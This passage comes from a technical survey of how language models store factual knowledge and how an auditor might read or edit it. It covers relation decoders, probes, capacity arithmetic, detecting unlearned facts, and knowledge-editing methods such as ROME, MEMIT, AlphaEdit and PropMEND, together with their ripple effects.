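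Experiments by other researchers fit this account. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested two-step questions whose middle entity appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They also designed networks that run their layers twice and pass the middle entity to the second run as a token embedding, much as if the network had written it down. When trained to predict only the answer, two of the three versions answered almost perfectly. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, they improved and then got worse, although they still recalled both facts. At a larger scale, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered about half of a set of two-step birth-year questions. Most of their advantage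 over the other models vanished when 500 tokens of background text came first.

Written steps could greatly reduce an auditor's work. With 2,048 subjects and 16 relations, there are 32,768 single facts but 134 million four-step questions. If the network always answers by writing down one step at a time, an auditor who has verified the single facts and the selector has covered all 134 million. The third premise (that a checked rule predicts untested answers) applies to the chains because they follow from the single facts, even though those facts are arbitrary.

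This depends on the network using the steps. Ravfogel and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models sometimes go straight from a multi-step question to the answer without explicitly representing the intermediate answer. If a network stores whole chains in its embeddings, each chain is a separate entry that could contradict the single facts. Correcting Carla's mentor in Carla's embedding would leave the old answer in Ann's. If the network instead has a lookup table in each layer, the auditor has to check that all the tables agree.

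### Counting the contents

A network needs many parameters to store random facts, even though each embedding needs to grow only with the logarithm of *N*. The network has *N* of these embeddings, so their total size grows in proportion to *N* log *N*.

There are 1000! ways to match 1,000 subjects one-to-one with 1,000 answers. Since *B* bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ possibilities, a format that can describe every matching needs at least log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530. If answers could repeat, it would need 9,966 bits. Knowing that every answer occurs exactly once saves 14 percent, and no arrangement of the weights can save more in general. Some matchings have a short description, such as "each person's rival is the next person on the list", but they are extremely rare. A format even ten bits shorter than the minimum could cover only about one matching in a thousand.

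In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured where transformers store this information. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformers that could memorise sets of random facts, and confirmed that the required embedding size grows with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, 19 numbers per embedding were enough, with only 4,617 weights in the rest of the network. The embedding table contained 99 percent of all the parameters, up from 25 percent for the smallest set of facts. For the larger sets, the transformers stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per parameter across the whole network, close to the roughly 2 bits that earlier researchers had measured in other transformers.

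An auditor can use these numbers to work out where the facts must be without understanding any neurons. The 49,920 facts amount to about 700,000 bits. Even if each of the 4,617 other weights held 32 bits of information about the facts, together they would hold only about a fifth of the total, so the embedding table must hold the rest. This partly answers the question of what an examination missed. This calculation would be much less useful for a large language model, because most of its weights are outside the embedding table.

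Basareh and colleagues also tested two kinds of structured facts. One used symmetric relations, where A being B's sibling means that B is A's, and the other used a relation that combined two others. With 360 or more facts, both kinds needed smaller embeddings than random facts did. This supports the first premise, that facts which follow from a shared structure can be described more briefly. However, the difference appeared only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts needed embeddings as large as the random ones did, so a network doesn't necessarily use the structure in its facts.

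### Checking the mechanism and checking the contents

The second premise was that an auditor can check a short description in full but can only sample a long list. When a network stores arbitrary facts, the selector is the short description and the embeddings are the long list.

The selector in the hand-designed network is easy to check because its effect on a number depends only on whether the number is 1 or −1, which block it is in, and which relation the question asks for. With ten relations, that makes 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 cases, however many subjects there are. The auditor also has to check the attention step and confirm that no two codes are too similar. After that, they know that the network will correctly return any fact its embeddings contain, including facts added later.

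The auditor still doesn't know whether those facts are true. For 1,000 subjects and ten relations, the embeddings contain 10,000 answers, or about 85,300 bits, and the auditor has to compare each answer with a trusted source. Asking the network 10,000 questions would take just as many comparisons, so the structure gives almost no benefit to someone who only wants to know whether the answers are right.

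If the selector is sound, changing one subject's embedding can affect only questions that use that embedding, so an auditor knows where to look for side effects. The auditor can also read the stored answers directly, which is useful if a network might answer differently during testing. Both advantages depend on every answer passing through the selector, as all answers do in the construction.

The evidence is weaker for a trained network. Nobody appears to have proved that a learned selector works for all possible contents, as Gross and colleagues proved bounds for the largest-of-four network. An auditor could repeat the replacement test with many random sets of facts and estimate how often the selector fails, but this would still be sampling. The auditor also needs some known facts for each relation to fit the linear maps, and could easily miss a relation they didn't know the network had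 learned.

Lookup storage can also keep the mechanism separate from the contents. Garcia and colleagues built transformers in which attention finds the subject and a fact-storing MLP supplies the answer. They could give a transformer new facts by replacing its MLP, with almost no effect on the facts they meant to keep. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks to memorise random strings of 100 binary digits. After training on a second set of strings, a network had forgotten the first. When the researchers restored its old MLP but kept the new attention weights, its accuracy on the first set rose above chance again. Attention had become a fairly general way of identifying a string, and the MLP held the contents, which is the reverse of what Ravfogel and colleagues found.

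A reusable mechanism that can be checked once is therefore not unique to structured storage. The embeddings add a layout that makes the contents easier to read. An auditor also can't assume which part of a network holds the contents, because that can depend on the task and on whether training can change the embeddings.

Real names also complicate the picture. Each subject in these experiments is a single token with its own embedding, whereas "Michael Jordan" is at least two tokens and has no embedding of its own. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that language models may build an equivalent vector in their middle layers, and their tests on pretrained models offer some support for this. If so, the selector could act only after earlier layers had retrieved the facts about Jordan, and the Google DeepMind team couldn't explain that retrieval.

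## Reading many facts with one linear map per relation

A language model's early layers build a hidden state for a name such as Michael Jordan. If every person's hidden state holds the same kind of fact in the same way, an auditor might be able to read everyone's sport with one tool and everyone's native language with another, without knowing how the model retrieves those facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such tools in models trained on ordinary text. They found fairly good ones for about half of the relations they tried, but the tools for several others were nearly useless.

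### Building a relation decoder

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let *s* be the hidden state at the end of his name, in an early or middle layer, and *o* the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model picks its next token. The layers in between amount to a complicated function *F*, with *o* = *F*(*s*). A relation decoder replaces that function with one multiplication and one addition:

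*F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* and the constant vector *b* are the same for every musician. Another relation, such as a company's headquarters, needs its own *W* and *b*.

The method for estimating them is like drawing a tangent to a curve. If a curve has a height of 5 at *s* = 2 and a slope of 3 there, its height nearby is about 5 + 3(*s* − 2), or 3*s* − 1. For vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each number in *o* would change if each number in *s* changed slightly. Hernandez and colleagues proceed as follows:

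1. Choose eight subjects, such as eight musicians.
2. Run the model on each one, with the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and calculate the Jacobian *J* at that subject.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get *W*, and average the eight values of *F*(*s*) − *Js* to get *b*.
4. Multiply *W* by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), because the measured slopes are too shallow.

The decoder therefore comes from the model's own computation. The usual alternative is to train a probe on many correct answers, but the probe can learn to solve the task itself, which makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. Hernandez and colleagues do tune one setting for each relation, the layer from which they take *s*.

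The facts are in the subjects' hidden states, and the decoder only picks one out, like the selector in the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues. Two results support this. Like the probe for athletes' sports, decoders worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. They worked much worse on the subject's raw embedding, before the early layers had added anything. In GPT-J, *W* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, while the test set for capitals has 24 countries, so a decoder is not a short description of the facts.

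### Agreement with the model, not with the truth

Hernandez and colleagues score a decoder by its faithfulness, which is how often its top next token matches the model's own. By this measure, reproducing a model's mistake counts as a success. But they tested decoders only on facts that the model gets right, which for GPT-J was 4,652 of 9,696 facts about people, places and companies. An auditor therefore can't use their scores to judge how well decoders predict a model's errors.

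They also tested whether GPT-J uses the information that the decoder reads. They ran the decoder backwards to calculate how to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the answer would become "guitar", then made the change and let the model continue. Across all 47 relations, these edits produced the intended answer 81 percent of the time on average, while faithfulness averaged only 59 percent. For currencies, the figures were 98 and 58 percent. A decoder can therefore find directions that the model uses even when it is too inaccurate to name the answer.

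Decoders are probably most useful to an auditor when a model's output is false. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence a third time. Other prompts stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. All of them concerned facts that GPT-J would otherwise get right. They then applied the decoder for the relation to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here England:

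| Prompt | Model's first choice is true | Decoder's first choice is true | Truth in decoder's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 78% |

So the model often still represented London when it was about to output Oslo. An auditor could use this to distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact but outputs something else. But the decoder reads what the model has stored, so if the model had learned in training that the capital was Oslo, the decoder would presumably return Oslo too. The decoder also failed to rank the correct answer first in 37 to 46 percent of cases, and in a real audit nobody would know which ones.

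### How uneven the decoders are

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurements on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. A decoder for capitals matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time, and one for people's fathers matched it 7.5 percent of the time. The table compares some of their results with those of Hernandez and colleagues:

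| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 92% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 95% |
| Country's currency | 58% | 40% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 47% |
| Company's headquarters | 21% | 54% |
| Person's mother | 14% | 7% |
| Person's father | 7% | 7% |
| Company's chief executive | 6% | 5% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues also count questions that the model gets wrong. Their figure for capitals is based on fewer than ten countries, so one answer changes it by more than ten percentage points. They also chose each decoder's settings on the same subjects they scored, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic. None of this could explain a gap as large as the one between capitals and fathers.

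A model may have the facts even when the score is low. GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. They suggest that the model may have too many possible people to encode linearly in one layer. An auditor who relied on decoders would badly underestimate what GPT-J has stored about companies.

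Linear decoders are most faithful on relations that follow a rule. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested GPT-J on word forms, such as plurals, as well as on general knowledge and word meanings. Decoders were 95 percent faithful on 14 word-form relations and 61 percent on the rest. Without the constant *b*, the scores were 90 and 40 percent, so for word forms the matrix alone is nearly as faithful as the full decoder. This supports the argument about structure, but people usually audit models for their knowledge of the world, not of word forms.

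### What the subject's vector already carries

Rohweder and colleagues argue that the difference between relations lies mostly in the subject's hidden state, rather than in how linear each relation is. They support this with a tool they call the entity lens, which has no information about the relation.

For France, the entity lens uses the prompt "France is known for". It calculates a Jacobian for each of several other countries under the same prompt, as in a relation decoder. It then applies each Jacobian to the difference between France's hidden state and that country's, and averages the results. This ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the model associates it with France as opposed to the other countries. Rohweder and colleagues checked where the model's answers about capitals, currencies and other attributes ranked. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 31,000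 for currencies.

Over 28 relations, the lens's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation decoders (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out any one type of subject, such as people, and hardly changed when they allowed for how common the answer tokens are. The lens's scores therefore predict fairly well whether a relation will be decodable, even though the lens doesn't use the relation. This is probably because a decoder works when the subject's vector already carries the answer prominently, as the vector for France does with Paris.

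The result is weaker in other models. In six more, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In three of those (GPT-J, Qwen3 8B and, narrowly, Mistral 7B), the simpler method of passing the subject's hidden state straight to the model's output layer did better. The correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt, and ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across different versions in Qwen3 8B.

The lens also mispredicts how well decoders do on relations with very few or very many possible answers. A decoder for the gender of a name can do well by choosing between two words, even if nobody would say the name is "known for" its gender. The relations for a person's father and a company's chief executive have hundreds of possible answers, and their decoders do badly even when the lens gives the relations a moderate score. The decoder for a person's university scores higher than it should because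 decoders predict only the first token of an answer. OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a decoder that does the same is counted as correct for those people without identifying any university.

Within a single relation, the lens predicts poorly which facts a decoder will get right, with a median correlation of only 0.24. One reason is that the model may associate a name with the wrong entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens's top token for him was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top tokens included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. An auditor who applied an occupation decoder to Thommessen could read the vector accurately and still learn nothing about the actor.

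### Common facts are easier to read

How prominently a subject's vector encodes an answer seems to depend partly on how often the training text mentions the two together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied this in OLMo models, whose training data is public. They searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. They then built decoders at eight stages of training and tested them by editing, as Hernandez and colleagues had done.

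In OLMo-7B, the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the edits. Once that average reached about 1,000, edits succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training didn't matter, and relations that passed the threshold early had good decoders early.

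A model can recall rare facts correctly even when no linear map decodes them well. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44 percent of the time. So the model recalls these facts in some other way, which might be closer to lookup storage. This is a problem for auditors, who have the most reason to worry about rare facts.

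Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in OLMo-3-7B's training data, joint mentions had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, well below the 0.74 for the entity lens. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different measures of decoder quality. Still, the hidden state evidently contains information about decodability that the counts don't capture.

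Researchers can also use the link in reverse, to estimate what was in a model's training data when the developer hasn't released it. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo's decoders and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object was mentioned were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a predictor that used only the model's answers and confidence. The gain was much smaller for joint mentions of a subject and an object. Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 mentions from the decoder's results on Prince William and 131 from those on Prince Harry.

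### Trained probes find more

Some of the failures may come from estimating a decoder on only eight examples. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on many more facts in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They trained the probes to map a subject's hidden state directly to the output vector for the first token of the answer, then tested them on subjects that weren't in the training data.

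They scored each probe by its mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The average for people was only 0.44 at the input embeddings. The best layers were usually 50 to 80 percent of the way through the model, which fits the idea that language models build up a readable vector as they process a name.

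Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on an independent set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, restricted to facts that the models could recall. The probes got 53 to 55 percent right, three to four times as many as always guessing the most common answer would, but an auditor using them would still misread nearly half of the facts. These facts are not random, as they were in the small networks, so a probe can partly guess. For example, it might learn that people with Italian-sounding names usually speak Italian. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They didn't repeat their most convincing test of the small networks, which was to swap in new facts.

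### What 47 decoders have in common

An auditor covering many relations would have a lot to store and inspect if each relation needed its own matrix of 16.8 million numbers. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that most of these numbers are redundant. The 47 decoders for GPT-J have about 788 million parameters in total, and a single network with fewer than a million can replace them all.

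The network compresses its inputs before combining them. In one version, it could reduce the subject's vector from 4,096 numbers to 100 and the relation's vector from 4,096 to 8. A block of 100 × 8 × 100 numbers would combine the two into 100 numbers, and a final matrix would expand those back to 4,096. This version would have 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 80,000 parameters, or about 932,000.

Christ and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true answer, so their scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. By that measure, the compressed decoders did much better than the originals, which averaged 41 percent, but only the compressed decoders had been trained on the right answers. Although the compression is real, the compressed decoders were not very accurate on subjects held out of training. In a larger set of 79 relations, they averaged 42 percent on those subjects,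 against 30 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

To find out why so much compression is possible, Christ and colleagues applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They found groups of decoders that worked on one another's relations. Decoders for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, scoring around 65 percent whichever one was used. The occupation decoder even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic decoder did. Other groups involved countries, years or antonyms.

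Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract properties. A decoder fitted to cities and their countries extracts something like "the country connected with this", so it also works for landmarks and first names. One group of decoders does something even simpler and mostly copies part of the subject, which is enough to get from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after. The decoder for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" can begin with the same token.

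Shared properties can't be the only reason for the compression, though, because the original 47 relations overlap little and still compress further than they would if each decoder were simplified separately. Christ and colleagues infer that the decoders share some other regularity, but they don't identify it.

### Why a decoder is a weak certificate

Suppose an auditor fits a decoder for countries' capitals, tests it on France, Japan and Egypt, and gets Paris, Tokyo and Cairo. A decoder for largest cities would have passed the same test, and one that returned the city most often mentioned with each country might have too. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the decoder reads the capital relation, and the auditor can't rely on it for Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney.

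Rohweder and colleagues ran nearly this test. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B gives both cities correctly. The capital decoder produced the right capital for only 12 of them. Some of its mistakes, such as Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland, are what one would expect if it reads a broader property. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the standard dataset, but for only five of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text.

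Each decoder adds a constant, which is the same for every country, to a part that it computes from the country with a matrix. They then swapped the matrices between decoders. The capital decoder still named 12 capitals with the matrix from the largest-city decoder. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. With a matrix estimated from a question about currencies, the decoders named 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, and with the constants alone they named none. So the capital decoder is specific to capitals mostly because of its constant, while its matrix supplies more general information about the country.

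Decoders therefore respond somewhat to the exact relation, but they are much less specific than their labels suggest. To certify a decoder, an auditor would first have to identify similar relations, then test the decoder on subjects for which those relations and the intended one have different answers. Rare subjects would need separate tests.

Arithmetic is an encouraging exception. Christ and colleagues trained their compressed network on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", leaving some out. The network then produced decoders for the missing relations that were 96 percent accurate on average. With ordinary relations, it succeeded on a missing relation only when the training set contained one so similar that the two decoders were practically interchangeable. When facts follow a rule, as with modular addition and the months, knowing some of them helps to predict the rest.

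### Signs that a model never learned a fact

When a decoder returns nonsense, the model may never have learned the fact, or may store it in a form the decoder can't read, as GPT-J does with chief executives. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose a way to recognise unlearned facts from the position of the hidden state. They treat each memorised fact as a basin, a region the hidden state settles into whenever the model recalls that fact. A fact the model never learned has no basin, and the hidden state ends up far from all the known basins.

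Researchers trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5-3B to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up identifiers. For each identifier, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several differently worded questions to find the centre of its region. They then measured the distance from a new question's hidden state to the nearest centre. It was less than 32 for identifiers the model had memorised and more than 104 for ones it had never seen.

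The usual alternative is to look at the entropy of the output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. But entropy was almost zero for about 13 percent of the invented codes, so the model was as confident in them as in real ones. To catch every invented code, an auditor would have had to reject 99.5 percent of the correct answers using entropy, but none using distance.

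The method also worked on 196 factual questions in ordinary language, without any added weights. Given one question on which the model recalled the fact and one on which it invented an answer, distance distinguished the two every time and entropy did so 62 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, distance succeeded 86 percent of the time and entropy 66 percent. A memorised falsehood should have its own region, so distance can at best show that a model has learned a claim, not that the claim is true.

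Such internal signs may become more important as models grow. In 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues found that larger models invented answers less often, but gave a greater share of their invented answers with near-total confidence. The rate of confidently invented answers rose from under 0.5 percent in the smallest models to about 18 percent in the largest.

Distance is much less useful when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised, because the hidden state usually starts out nearest to the right region and the answer goes wrong as the model generates further tokens. An auditor also needs a list of facts the model has learned to calculate the centres, and a fact missing from the list could look like one the model never learned. Liang and colleagues had a complete list because they taught the model the codes themselves, and they say calculating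 centres at the scale of a deployed model remains an open problem.

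## Changing one fact: what follows and what does not

Editing tests structure more directly than reading does. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. If the model derives the tower's country from its city, its answer for the country should also change to France. If it stores the two facts separately, that answer should still be the United States. Edits also bear on the auditor's third question, whether a change did only what the editor intended.

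Edits to language models usually carry over to rewordings of the edited sentence but to few of its consequences. This is weaker evidence against structured representations than it seems, because the editing methods may insert the new answer without changing those representations.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way to locate a fact and a way to rewrite it. The first, causal tracing, is a form of patching that compares three runs of the model:

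1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle. The researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes Seattle much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean hidden state. The more the probability of Seattle recovers, the more that hidden state matters.

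Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position had a much larger effect than restoring attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

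Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix *W* in one of these MLPs as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key, which identifies the subject, and returns a value, which carries what the layer has stored about it. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key *k*\*. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the activity inside the MLP at the last token.
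2. Find the value *v*\*. Search for an output vector that makes the model answer Paris, while penalising changes to how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The update is called rank-one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector.

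The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. If another subject has the key *k*, the layer's output for it changes by (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) multiplied by:

*s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

If *s* is 0, that subject is unaffected. If *s* is 0.3, it receives 30 percent of the change meant for the Space Needle. Side effects in the edited layer therefore depend on how much the keys overlap, whether or not the facts are related.

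Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in almost every case, and in 96 percent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the true answer 75 percent of the time, down from 78 percent before the edit.

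Some edits also changed what the model wrote about related facts. When they edited the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. These details were plausible given the edit, but they were fabricated. An auditor who finds that an edit has affected related answers still has to check whether the new answers are right.

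### Editing a layer that doesn't hold the fact

A successful edit does not prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there, using 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

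The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, they did find a relationship between tracing results and editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

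One reason for the low correlation is that ROME works at almost every layer. It achieved 99 percent of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. For the same reason, a successful edit can't show where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a strong new vector can probably outweigh the old answer wherever the model stores it.

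*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. Evidence from GPT-J suggests that a successful ROME edit shows very little about this. An auditor also can't assume that the edit erased the old fact, which may still be in the weights but overridden by a stronger signal.

### Six ways to check the consequences

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six things. As an invented example, suppose that Clara Voss is the mayor of Arden and has a sister, Ida, and that an edit gives Clara a brother, Paul, who is a surgeon.

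The table shows a question for each criterion. The last column gives the scores that Park, Kim and Jo (2025) report in *SUIT* for AlphaEdit on 100 real edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit is a method based on ROME that removes any part of the update that would act on a large sample of keys for facts the edit should preserve.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | AlphaEdit's score |
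|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name a sister of Paul | Clara | 0.210 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Clara's brother? | Surgeon | 0.482 |
| Compositionality II | Who is the brother of the mayor of Arden? | Paul | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the brother of Mayor Voss? | Paul | 1.000 |
| Preservation | Who is Clara's sister? | Ida | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | Where was Clara born? | As before | 0.597 |

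AlphaEdit scored perfectly when the question used another name for the subject, but poorly when the model had to combine the new fact with something else. Its score of zero is the most surprising, because the answer is simply the name that the edit inserted. MEMIT also scored zero, as did Park and colleagues' own method.

A likely reason is that the question never names Clara. The edit takes effect when an early layer processes her name. If the model identifies the mayor of Arden only in a later layer, the computation has already passed the edited weights. The small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues had a similar problem with chained questions. But 100 edits is a small test, and an exact zero for three methods could partly reflect the questions themselves. More generally, *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst on two-step questions and that performance falls further as the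 number of steps grows.

Some of the benchmark's questions are too easy. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that 31.9 percent of the answers in their test set appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could get them right by repeating it. Others require obscure facts. A model that has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the British prime minister's siblings, however well it has learned that Starmer holds the office.

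### Attempts to make edits spread

PropMEND trains a second network to improve the edit. Training a model on a new sentence normally produces a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to make the sentence more probable. The second network learns to modify this gradient by training on thousands of examples in which the edited model must answer questions about the consequences of the new fact.

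On the RippleEdits questions whose answers were not in the edit, this raised accuracy from 9.2 percent before editing to 22.4 percent. The best other editing method reached 12.7 percent. Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test from well-known countries, people and other entities. Each new fact was about an invented person, for example that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States. The model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, then had to answer questions such as what currency is used in the country where he was born. It correctly answered about 91 percent of the direct versions, such as what currency is used in the United States. The table gives its accuracy on the two-step versions. "Familiar" means the entities and relations had appeared in the second network's training.

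| Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Further training of all weights on the new text | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND with a larger network and more examples | 98.5% | 17.8% |
| New fact placed in the prompt, no edit | 63.1% | 51.9% |

Scaling up PropMEND made it nearly perfect on familiar material but did not improve its results on questions where both the entities and the relations were new. It seems to have learned to extend edits to the kinds of consequence it was trained on, but not a general way to connect a new fact to the rest of the model's knowledge. Stating the fact in the prompt worked far better on unfamiliar material. Cohen and colleagues had also found that a simple method of this kind did best on their benchmark.

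*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) writes the consequences of an edit into the model as further edits. The system searches Wikidata for rules, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and keeps those that the language model itself rates as true or usually true. When someone changes who a person's father is, the system queries the model for the new father's spouse and inserts her as the mother. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 percent.

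The improvement comes from treating the model's knowledge as a list. A program outside the model applies the rule, and the edit then stores each result separately. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as they add rules. In a control, they used only questions for which the model already had the intermediate facts. Without the extra edits, a close relative of MEMIT still got only 19.5 percent right, so missing background knowledge can't explain most of the failures.

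In June 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced a method that plans all the changes together, in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They first measured how five existing editors affected neighbouring facts in GPT-J. On average, 63 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

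Their method, JNO, chooses new value vectors for the edited fact and its consequences at the same time. It discourages very different values for subjects with similar keys, since one matrix would have to change a lot to separate them. It also limits the change where an edited key is close to the key of a fact that should stay the same. If the planned vectors still don't produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit, which happened in about 4 percent of cases.

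On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1 percent on logical generalisation, against 63.1 percent for the best competing method, and 72.4 percent on relation specificity, against 58.7 percent. These figures aren't comparable with Park and colleagues' scores, because every method in the JNO experiments, including AlphaEdit, also edited the neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit's logical generalisation was 60.5 percent as a result. Like ChainEdit, JNO needs someone to supply the consequences in advance.

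### Predicting the damage from overlap

The ROME formula implies that an edit will disturb other subjects whose key vectors resemble that of the edited subject. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?*, a workshop paper, measured the angles between key vectors in three families of models. The keys for random tokens were close to perpendicular, which would keep interference low, but the keys for the subjects of facts overlapped considerably more.

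Park and colleagues found that much of this overlap comes from a part of each key that is nearly the same for many subjects, perhaps because it encodes something like being a proper noun. In the first edited layer of Llama 3 8B, this shared part accounted for 81 percent of the effect of AlphaEdit's update on neighbouring subjects. Their method, SUIT, removes the shared part from the key before making the edit. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the model edited with SUIT still gave the right answer for 74 percent of neighbouring facts, compared with 31 percent under AlphaEdit. By 5,000 edits, the figure for SUIT had dropped to 20 percent.

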